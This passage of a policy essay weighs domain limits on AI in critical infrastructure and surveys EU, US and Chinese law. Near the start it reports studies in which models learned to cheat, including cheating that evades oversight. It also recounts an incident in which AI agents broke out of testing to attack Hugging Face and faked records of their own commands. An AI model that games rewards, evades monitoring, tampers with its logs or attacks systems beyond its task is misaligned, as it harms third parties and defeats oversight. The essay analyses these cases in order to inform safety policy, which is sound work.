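| Cheating that does minor harm | Cheating that does serious harm | 28% | 78% |
| Cheating with nobody watching | Cheating that requires evading oversight | 23% | 50% |
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Treating men and women equally | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Protecting app users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
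| Describing risky acts by animals and soldiers | Advising people on physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The first two rows come from the cheating study and the others from Bakman and colleagues, who give a range because they tested four models. Both studies made it fairly easy for the behaviour to spread. The cheating tasks were similar in structure, and each included a description of how the model would be scored. Bakman and colleagues' test questions resembled the training questions, though rewording them reduced the effect without removing it.

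Newer models also differ widely in how often they cheat before any such training. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking*, Gemini 3 Pro cheated on more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on fewer than 10%, although they may have recognised that they were being tested.

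Context confusion is an argument for some kind of domain limit. The bad advice stayed mostly within one subject, and general safety tests hardly detected it. Adding up to 4,000 examples of generally safe answers to the training did not reliably help, but adding correct examples from the affected subject did. A company that moved a well-behaved sales model into a waterworks might therefore miss a fault that nobody would have seen in a shop, and a rule against such moves would prevent that.

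Emergent misalignment and learned cheating are harder to confine because they can spread across subjects. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then rewarded them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. The model learned those habits on ordinary tasks, such as recreating a software package, that are low-stakes by almost any definition.

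### The climb to Armageddon

Confinement might leak and still be better than nothing. An argument by three philosophers suggests that it could be worse than nothing. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her. Her friend should therefore refuse. They call their argument about AI a "climb to Armageddon", and it has four premises:

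1. AI will fail disastrously at some point. They define such a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we should not take it.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle rather than a policy proposal. Anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant has to say which premise is false.

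They do not discuss domain limits, but their argument is easy to extend to such limits. Suppose a government keeps AI out of the power grid. AI then makes its mistakes in shops, where they do little harm, and the public comes to trust it. Meanwhile, companies keep building stronger models. Years later, the government gives in to commercial pressure and lifts the limit, or an AI system gets around it. The first disaster then involves a far more powerful system than the one that would have caused a blackout without the limit.

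Suppose, purely for illustration, that the damage AI could do doubles every year and that a domain limit delays the first disaster by four years. The delay alone would make the disaster 16 times as damaging. If the limit also halved the chance of a disaster and cut the damage to a tenth of what it would otherwise be at that time, the expected loss would be 16 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.8 times what it would be without the limit. The limit would then be slightly better than nothing. With a five-year delay, it would be worse than nothing, because the expected loss would be 1.6 times as large as without it.

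The first premise is the easiest to doubt. Nobody knows that AI will ever kill 10,000 people, and Cappelen and colleagues allow that a superintelligent AI might ignore us. People could also pause AI development, which would keep the climber at four feet. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objected that a pause is the main measure many safety advocates want. A domain limit would give people more time to decide on a pause, if they used that time.

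The second premise assumes that an AI's power largely determines the damage it can do, but its access matters too. A strong model that can only recommend films may do less harm than a weak one that controls a dam. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar point when they imagine fixing handles to the cliff, which the climber can grab as she falls, so that climbing higher no longer means a worse fall. They accept that handles could be a great idea. A domain limit works partly like the handles, because it reduces the damage a failure can do as well as the chance of one.

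It is unclear whether a domain limit makes AI more powerful before it fails, as the third premise requires. A good safety record could attract investors and speed up development. But the limit would close some valuable markets to AI companies, leaving them with less money to spend on the next model. Cappelen and colleagues accept safety measures that do not help the danger grow. Locking the front door, for instance, does not make burglars more dangerous. A domain limit seems closer to a lock if it mostly keeps AI away from valuable targets, and closer to chalk if companies use it to persuade the public that their models are safe.

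Someone who accepted this argument would also have a reason to put unready AI into the power grid now, so that a disaster would happen while models are still fairly weak. Hardly anyone would run that experiment on a city when a simulated grid could reveal many of the same faults without harming anybody.

### Do small failures teach enough?

Another reply is that confinement allows many small failures in shops and offices rather than postponing failure, and developers can learn from these before they build anything stronger. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this reply in which a worse first failure teaches people more. They answer that their argument applies again each time AI grows more powerful after a failure. People and organisations are also slow to put lessons into practice, and AI may improve faster than they do.

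OpenAI's experience supports both sides, because the company received a warning that did little harm but did not learn enough from it. One of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled the server crash in July did not know how important the team's observation was, so staff fixed the server and restarted the tests, and the agents had a message board again within days.

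The attack itself changed much more, even though nobody died. OpenAI paused some of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In Congress, the attack helped to prompt a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

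People can learn from a small failure only if they notice it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". METR found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command, though only on a small scale. More capable agents might hide a whole attack, and people would then learn nothing from it until the damage was obvious.

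People may also learn the wrong things from failures in a shop. When a vending machine agent sells tungsten cubes at a loss, its developers learn that it is gullible, but they learn very little about how it would respond to a failing transmission line. Developers who rely on low-stakes experience would still need tests that resemble the high-stakes job.

### What confinement still does

A defender of the domain limit can accept most of this and still argue that the limit reduces the risk. On this view, an AI system outside the grid has to do a lot more to cause a blackout than one that already controls the grid, and the extra work gives people a chance to stop it.

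In the attack on Hugging Face, three days passed between the new message board and the first code that the agents ran on the company's servers. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on those tests. But an agent that already dispatched power stations could cause a blackout with its next command, without needing a message board, stolen passwords or accomplices.

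Suppose an outside agent has to complete five steps to reach a control system, and people have a 20% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. If the steps are independent, they would stop it about 67% of the time. An agent that already has authorised access skips all five steps. The defenders' real odds against the outside agent could be much worse, because hundreds of agents can share what they learn and one blind spot may hide several steps. Even then, the agent with authorised access would have the easier job.

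A confined model is also less disruptive to switch off. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated its research model and restricted access to it. The company accepted delays to its research, but no customer lost a service. Switching off a model that ran a national grid could cause a blackout. GPT-5.6 Sol would have been harder to withdraw than the research model because it already had public users.

These benefits depend on how capable the AI is. Keeping a model that merely makes mistakes out of the control room removes almost all of the danger there. Confinement might give defenders a few more days against agents like those in July, as long as somebody is watching and has the authority to act. It would help far less against a system that could break in on its own within minutes and hide its tracks. Utilities would have to make their equipment hard for any intruder to reach, whether or not they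 used AI themselves.

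## Where would the line run, and could it be enforced?

Before passing even an imperfect domain limit, a legislature has to define what the limit forbids, and inspectors have to be able to tell when an operator is breaking it. Many real products are not as easy to classify as the film recommender and the dispatch model.

### Five products near the line

Suppose a utility uses a chatbot to schedule its maintenance crews. The chatbot reads job reports, texts the crews each morning and reschedules jobs when someone is ill. Versions 1 and 2 forbid it because it runs on an LLM. Version 3, which bans autonomous control, is harder to apply because nobody approves each message, but the chatbot directs people rather than equipment. Version 4 allows it because the chatbot performs no safety function.

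Version 4 may be too permissive here. Suppose an emergency valve develops a fault about once in 50 years, and crews can find the fault only by testing the valve. If they test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time. If the chatbot keeps postponing tests so that they happen every two years, that doubles to 2%. The utility could prevent this by setting a maximum interval between tests that the chatbot cannot change.

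A power trader who buys electricity for supermarkets might use a narrow model to forecast how much the supermarkets will need. Versions 2, 3 and 4 allow this. Under version 1, the answer depends on whether the law treats a trading firm as part of the electricity system. One bad forecast mostly costs the trader money. But 20 traders might each buy for 1,000 megawatts of demand and typically be wrong by 2%, or 20 megawatts. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the combined error is typically about 90 megawatts. If all 20 use the same model and it forecasts 2% too little for everyone, the shortfall is 400 megawatts, which the grid operator has to find at short notice. The number of traders who share a model may therefore matter more to the grid than how the law classifies them.

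Every version of the proposal allows AI to write the code for a pump controller. A legislature could forbid programmers to use AI for such code, but an inspector can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a line, and ordinary programming tools now suggest code as people type. Testing all such code to the same standard would be more practical.

A cloud provider might use an AI agent to move customers' programs between servers, so that one machine runs an online game at noon and a hospital's patient records an hour later. The provider may not know which program is which. Applying the law to the whole company would take the agent away from the game studio too, while exempting the company would leave the hospital relying on an agent that it could not legally use on its own servers. One solution is for the hospital to rent servers that the agent cannot control, at least for systems that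 patients' lives depend on, though less critical ones, such as appointment letters, could stay where they are.

Lastly, a water company may buy alarm software with no AI in it and then receive an update that adds an LLM to summarise the alarms. Under versions 1 and 2, the company would then be breaking the law without having chosen to use AI. It could refuse the update, but that might leave a security hole unfixed. Its contract could require the vendor to supply security fixes separately and deliver new AI features switched off.

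| Product | 1. No AI at all | 2. No general-purpose AI | 3. No autonomous control | 4. No AI in safety functions | 5. AI only after assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that schedules crews | Forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed | With evidence |
| Trader's demand forecast | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| AI-written controller code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
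| Cloud provider's agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed | Unclear |
| Alarm summaries added in an update | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | With new evidence |

Only version 4 is clear in all five cases, and it allows everything. Version 2 does nearly as well in the table, but it needs a definition of "general-purpose" that settles cases such as whether a small language model trained only to read fault reports counts as narrow.

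### What experts thought of a ban in 2024

The best available survey of expert opinion on such a rule is *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Of the 303 specialists invited, who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, 76 replied. They rated 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take, including "prohibiting high-stakes applications". The table shows the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that a measure would reduce each kind of risk.

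| Measure | Disruption of critical sectors | Harm to democratic processes | CBRN risks | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% |
| Independent audits before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% |
| Restricting models' capabilities | 72% | 49% | 75% | 33% |
| Prohibiting high-stakes applications | 61% | 46% | 55% | 41% |

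For critical sectors, the prohibition tied for 19th out of 27 measures, though a clear majority thought it would help. Twenty-five of the 76 experts strongly agreed that it would work, only one fewer than for independent audits. Audits scored higher overall because many more experts somewhat agreed.

Uuk and colleagues asked participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. The ratings therefore don't measure whether anyone could enforce a ban. Only eight of the 76 participants specialised in critical infrastructure and six worked in industry, so the sample included few people who would have to apply a ban. Participants were also judging models of the GPT-4o generation.

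The line would be difficult for a developer to enforce. A developer can forbid high-stakes uses in its terms of service, but a customer can ask for a schedule for 12 pumps without mentioning that they belong to a waterworks. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, may never see the request and cannot withdraw the copies.

A ban might also make people less careful about the uses it permits. A regulator that assumes every permitted use is safe could overlook a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers. The regulator could reduce this danger by extending mandatory reporting of serious incidents, the measure the experts rated highest for critical sectors, to permitted uses.

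No later survey seems to have asked experts to rate the same ban. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of safety measures, leaves out measures for specific sectors and does not judge how well any measure works. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts picked out information technology, finance and national security as especially vulnerable to AI. A line would be hard to draw in the first two, as the cloud provider example shows.

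The experts in that study put the chance of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The $100 billion figure falls within the range of estimated losses from the Texas freeze of 2021, so a disaster could qualify without threatening civilisation. Even so, the experts' estimates support acting soon, though not this ban in particular.

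### Rules for uses and rules for models

In the 2024 survey, more experts thought critical sectors would be protected by restricting what models can do than by restricting where people use them. Policymakers have also disagreed about which to restrict. A rule on uses applies to whoever deploys AI in a particular setting, while a rule on models applies to the developer before anyone has chosen a setting.

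The best-known American clash was over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of large models, and companies that supply the computing power to train them, to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Developers would also have had to be able to turn off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

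In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on large models even for the most basic tasks, whether or not they were used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on those uses.

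Newsom's first point is strong for infrastructure. A narrow model that dispatches power stations might cost very little to train and would escape a rule based on size, but it could still cause a blackout. Size is also becoming a worse guide to ability. Federal investigators found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts to collect answers from leading American models and copy their abilities, according to a joint report by two US House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Copying a model this way may take much less computing power than developing the original did.

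The second point is weaker. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities once, before customers adopt it. If 5,000 utilities use the model, a rule that covers only how AI is used may require 5,000 separate assessments by people who cannot see how the developer trained it. Many of these assessors would probably copy the developer's claims into their paperwork.

Some dangers arise before anyone deploys a model. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so it could have fallen under rules on how developers contain and monitor models in testing, but not under a rule on which fields may use AI.

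Rules on models still need a way to decide which models they cover. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the views of 166 experts, collected between August and October 2024, as California was deciding on SB 1047. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that regulators need several types of threshold for different purposes. For example, a regulator could choose which models to test based on computing power, then decide which precautions to require based on the test results.

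By 2026 American officials and legislators were pursuing both approaches. Newsom had signed a narrower law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. McNerney's California bill concerns uses by utilities, while the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in Congress after the Hugging Face attack, concerns the AI itself. Federal restrictions have also delayed particular models. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson 2026) reports that an export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks before it received limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model.

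There is little reason to regulate only developers or only the companies that use their models. If a utility connects a sound model to the wrong valve, the utility is the right company to regulate, but only the developer could have stopped a model that breaks out of a test. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts in the 2026 study placed primary responsibility on developers and on bodies such as governments, but considered users and the public the most vulnerable. A rule that covers only users would therefore leave the work of reducing the risk to the people with the least power to do it.

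### Would operators obey?

A government that restricts AI at home may worry about countries that do not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI across critical infrastructure. Kitson describes the concern that American restrictions on developers could help their Chinese competitors.

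This argument is stronger against limits on developing AI than against limits on using it in a waterworks. AI companies compete for customers around the world, but a water company in Ohio does not lose customers to one in Shanghai. The cost of holding back can also be modest. If Swissgrid's autopilot saves €20 million a year, giving it up would cost about €2 a year per person in Switzerland. The pressure would vary by sector, because banks, ports and telecommunications companies face more foreign competition, and factories care about the price of power.

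Pressure inside a utility may be harder to resist. Suppose a small water company cannot find enough staff for its night shift, and an AI system would save it $400,000 a year in wages and overtime. An inspector visits annually and has a 20% chance of noticing the system. For a ban to deter a manager who thinks only about money, the fine would have to exceed $2 million. If inspectors come every three years, it would have to exceed $6 million, which might bankrupt the company and leave its customers without a water supplier. The manager would know that a regulator might hesitate to impose such a fine.

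Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is similarly pessimistic. He predicts in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that utilities will ignore security and safety to save money up front. That is too sweeping, since many managers follow rules even when nobody is watching. But a ban that takes away an understaffed company's cheapest option will probably work better if the government also helps it hire staff.

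Jennifer Sensiba hopes that existing inspections could enforce a ban, which is plausible for some versions and unrealistic for others. An inspector who already checks pumps and chlorine tanks could also check which computers and accounts can send commands to the controllers. An AI system that connects through such an account leaves a trace. Version 4 and parts of version 3 are therefore comparatively easy to enforce, although the inspector would need training in networks as well as water treatment.

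Version 2 would be much harder to police. An operator puzzled by an alarm could photograph the screen, ask a chatbot on a personal phone and follow its advice, and the plant's computers would have no record of it. A company can ban phones from the control room, but it can't do much about an engineer who asks the same question at home.

Version 3 has a different weakness, which is that a person may approve whatever the AI suggests. An operator who has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of at most 72 seconds for each, yet the records would show a human decision every time. An inspector could test whether operators were really deciding by inserting a few obviously bad recommendations into a training session and counting how many they rejected.

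### Limits by supplier

Governments sometimes restrict a technology because of who made it rather than what it does. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned the technology of DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind R1, from federal civilian agencies' IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Zhang's *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes US policy as a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors rather than a general ban.

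The Republican chairs of the two House committees want to go further. Their joint report of November 2026 recommends barring models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, Smalley reports. The chairs compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. The House Intelligence Committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

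Testers may miss a fault that a developer planted on purpose, but a limit on suppliers can exclude developers who might have a reason to plant one. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that American companies could depend on suppliers who change their terms. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

Dependence is less of a problem, though, when the operator has already downloaded the model. The developer can withhold the next version but cannot remotely switch off a copy on the operator's isolated computer. If a closed model runs on the developer's servers, an operator in any country can lose access at once.

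A supplier's nationality is also a poor guide to accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on American models. Under a limit based only on nationality, a utility could let an American model dispatch power stations without approval but could not use a Chinese model to edit a maintenance plan. Attackers would also ignore the limit. The committees' report describes breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Avoiding Chinese AI would not have made the banks any less exposed to that tool.

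Open-weight models make it hard to enforce a ban on a named company. The company's name is on its invoices, but according to the report, anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese models. An engineer could write controller software with such a tool without knowing which model it uses.

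For this reason, the chairs also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Such a list could also help enforce a domain limit. A water company that received one with every update would at least learn about the new alarm assistant before switching it on. But the list would depend on vendors' honesty, and it would not show what the assistant could access once it was running.

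## What does the law already restrict?

Legislators in the European Union, the United States and China have mostly set conditions on AI in critical infrastructure rather than banning it. The EU has the most detailed law. A California bill that would have required human control of AI in power and gas networks stalled in May 2026. The closest thing to a ban on AI across a whole field is in nuclear weapons, and it rests more on policy than on law.

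### How the EU AI Act treats infrastructure

The EU's AI Act is law, though its rules for infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. It lets companies sell and use "high-risk" systems under certain conditions and places few or no rules on most other AI. It also bans a short list of practices outright, none of which involves running power, water or transport. The newest bans, which took effect on December 2, 2026, cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Some of the EU's firmest rules therefore apply to consumer apps, which might have been classed as entertainment under a domain limit.

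The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that labeling a system high-risk does not prohibit it. The label depends on what a system is for, not on what kind of model it uses. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Besides critical infrastructure such as the power grid, they include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and influencing elections.

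Point 2 of the annex covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. That is far fewer fields than the 18 sectors in the NIS2 directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, lists three tests, all of which a system must meet. It must be a safety component, help to run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and have an operator that a national government has identified as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

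Suppose a water company installs an AI system that stops a chlorine pump when the dose rises too high. The system is high-risk if the government has identified the company as critical, but the same system is not high-risk at a village supplier that the government has not identified. This distinction makes some sense for a single accident, because a village supplier can poison fewer people. However, it overlooks faults shared across suppliers. If 500 small suppliers with 10,000 customers each used the same model, one flaw could affect five million people even if the government had identified none of the suppliers as critical.

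### What counts as a safety component

The EU rewrote its definition of a safety component in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. A component counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. AI that companies use only for purposes such as efficiency, automation or convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

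What the law restricts then depends largely on how directly a failure must cause the harm. The Commission takes a fairly strict view in its draft, and its AI Act Service Desk has published examples.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| System that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
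| Live translation between a transport control centre and drivers | Yes | Staff and drivers need to understand each other |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No | Other systems handle safety |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems work independently |
| Warning of a likely power cut | No | The operator decides what to do |
| Forecast of imbalances between supply and demand | No | No direct link to harm |

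The last example is hard to reconcile with the new definition. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the electricity supply. A long blackout endangers people's health, so the part of the definition about failure would seem to apply. The Commission's answer is that the link is too indirect. On that view, software like Swissgrid's autopilot, which acts on such forecasts, might escape as well, though the case would be weaker because nobody approves each activation. (Switzerland is outside the EU, so Swissgrid itself does not face the question.)

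The examples also conflict on anomaly detection. A system that finds unusual patterns in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown is high-risk, but one that finds unusual patterns for an operator to check is not. A supplier could describe many products either way. The European Commission maintains that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III, yet the operator's presence seems to be the difference between these two examples.

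These are the European Commission's proposed readings, not law. The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and *Classification of high risk AI systems* (Salgado Areias and de Sousa Costa, 2026) reports that it extended the deadline for comments to July 23.

The draft gives operators a useful incentive to keep conventional backup systems. Under the draft, a supplier deciding whether AI is a safety component should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. An operator that keeps a conventional emergency shutdown beside its AI therefore has a better chance of avoiding the high-risk rules. Version 4 of the proposal, no AI in safety functions, would require roughly this arrangement.

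### What falls outside

AI used solely for cybersecurity falls outside point 2, even at a power company. The Commission's examples include software that looks for intruders or identifies stolen data. The exclusion lets utilities adopt new defences quickly, which matters when attackers use AI too. But security software can also cause accidents. For example, a tool that blocks suspicious traffic might mistakenly cut a control room off from its substations. The exclusion would not cover a tool that also had a direct safety role.

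Point 2 also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because separate nuclear law covers them. It does not cover oil or hydrogen either.

A supplier whose product falls under Annex III can sometimes claim an exception under Article 6(3). The exception covers AI that performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. For example, software that only sorts documents into folders could qualify. The supplier decides whether its product qualifies, then has to document its reasoning and register the system.

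McCann FitzGerald expects the exception to matter little for infrastructure, since software that directly protects a plant does much more than sort documents. Software would not qualify just because a person approves its output. A supplier also could not avoid the rules by splitting an AI agent into small, harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would judge connected modules as one system.

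### Duties and delays

The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, train and test it on suitable data, document how it works and make sure it keeps records. The system must be accurate, robust and secure, and people must be able to oversee it. The operator has to follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and watch how the system performs. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

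This is a form of version 5, which allows AI only after assurance, but the assurance can be weak. For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the supplier normally checks its own compliance. Unless another law requires it, no independent body has to test the chlorine controller before a water company switches it on.

The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which give suppliers a recognised way to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

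Even after December 2027, the rules will not apply to systems that were already on the market, or to new copies of the same models, until their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells one unit in November 2027 could go on selling identical units for years. The only exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

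The exemption has a practical justification, since a utility can't easily replace working equipment every time the law changes. But it also gives suppliers a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then not improve it. Products built on LLMs change often, so many would probably lose the exemption quickly, while a narrow controller that nobody updates could keep it for decades.

### California's two bills

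California came closer to requiring a person's approval. SB 833, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure. E&E News reported that the Assembly held it up that year, and it was still pending there in May 2026. McNerney's second attempt, SB 1011, covered only electricity and gas utilities.

McNerney's original version of SB 1011 would have barred utilities from using a high-risk "automated decision system" unless a person reviewed and approved its output. The high-risk category included systems that switch power lines, adjust gas flow, set priorities for cutting off power to prevent wildfires, or change the maps and equipment records engineers rely on. A licensed engineer would have had to approve anything that amounted to an engineering decision.

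Utilities would also have had to test each system for 18 months, or another period the regulator chose, while people audited and approved every change. They would have had to give unions and affected staff 180 days' notice before introducing a system that materially changed people's jobs.

The definition also covered automatic reclosers and similar devices without AI, which must react faster than a person can. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications also noted that the bill did not specify whether the rules applied to equipment already in service. If they did, a utility might have had to put its existing grid monitoring system through 18 months of testing. The association of municipal utilities called the bill a "de-facto ban".

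The committee suggested leaving the details to the California Public Utilities Commission, which already regulates the prices and safety of private utilities. Under the amended bill, the commission would have adopted standards by January 1, 2028. Utilities would have had to disclose which AI models they used and what for, and file plans showing that they met the standards. A person would still have had to approve any AI that was high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations. City-owned utilities would have written their own policies, consistent with the state's.

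The utilities commission could also have prohibited a utility from using a particular model if it would harm safe, affordable and reliable service. This power is much narrower than a domain limit, because the commission could have stopped one utility from using a bad forecasting model while another kept using a good one.

Three Senate committees approved the bill: energy by 13 votes to 3 on April 13, privacy by 7 to 2 on April 20, and appropriations by 5 to 2 on May 14. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications summarised both sides' arguments for the full Senate. McNerney argued that AI makes things up and that, without human oversight, its mistakes could damage equipment or cut off thousands of homes. He also wanted to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. The bill's sponsors were unions, including several that represent utility workers.

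The opponents included San Diego Gas and Electric, Southern California Gas and the state's Chamber of Commerce. They argued that the utilities commission lacked the expertise to regulate AI and might block useful systems. The Chamber objected that even the new definition could cover power plant controls that utilities had used for decades. An association of public power companies complained that utilities without any AI would still have to write a policy about it.

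The Chamber had a point. The new definition covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A simple recloser arguably infers nothing, but a conventional program that calculates the cheapest way to run power stations might be covered. The legislature could have fixed this by limiting the bill to systems that learn from data.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer given how little California expected to spend. The appropriations committee expected costs in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That might pay for four or five specialists, who would have to write the standards and then review the plans of every private electricity and gas utility in the state.

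The unions' safety argument is partly connected to saving jobs, because staff who can run a grid without AI are the fallback when the AI fails. The amended bill protected employees needed for safe, affordable and reliable service, though unions and managers could easily disagree about who those employees are.

The full Senate never voted on SB 1011. On May 28, 2026, the Senate moved it to the inactive file at McNerney's request, and LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) lists no later action. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so another attempt would need a new bill.

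### Lighter rules in Montana and China

Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, protects people's right to own and use computers for lawful purposes. The state may restrict that right only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An official who wanted to ban AI from private waterworks would therefore have to show why a milder rule would not be enough, although the legislature could amend the act.

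The act imposes one duty concerning critical infrastructure. Anyone who deploys an AI system that wholly or partly controls such a facility must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. But the operator writes the policy after deploying the system, so the duty cannot keep an unready system out. The policy might still help the operator notice problems, or give a court a standard to hold the operator to after an accident.

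China also regulates how operators protect infrastructure but does not exclude AI from it. Under regulations that took effect in September 2021, operators of critical information infrastructure must test their network security at least once a year and give preference to secure products when they buy equipment. The government must review any purchase that might affect national security. These rules would cover an AI tool like any other network product. China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly govern services for the public, so they leave out much of what a utility might do with a model internally. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders have urged local governments to adopt AI across critical infrastructure, which also suggests that they do not intend to ban it.

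### A federal kill switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, concerns AI models rather than where people use them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Lieu's office, the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

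These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down completely. If an AI system could cause catastrophic harm, which is a broad trigger, the Department of Homeland Security could order the company to reduce the model's abilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down, depending on how severe the threat was. Companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve evidence, including the model's weights.

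A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The smallest company covered would earn about $1.4 million a day from its systems, so it would have a strong financial reason to obey. A company that earned $50 billion a year would earn about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to shut down. It would also have to consider its reputation and its liability for whatever the model did next.

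The bill would not stop a utility from using a covered model to run its grid, and it would not apply to a cheap, narrow model that did the same job. It could still reduce the danger if the department could act in time, though officials might hesitate to shut down a model if utilities had no fallback. The milder orders could help, since a developer might cut off dangerous users while hospitals and utilities kept their access.

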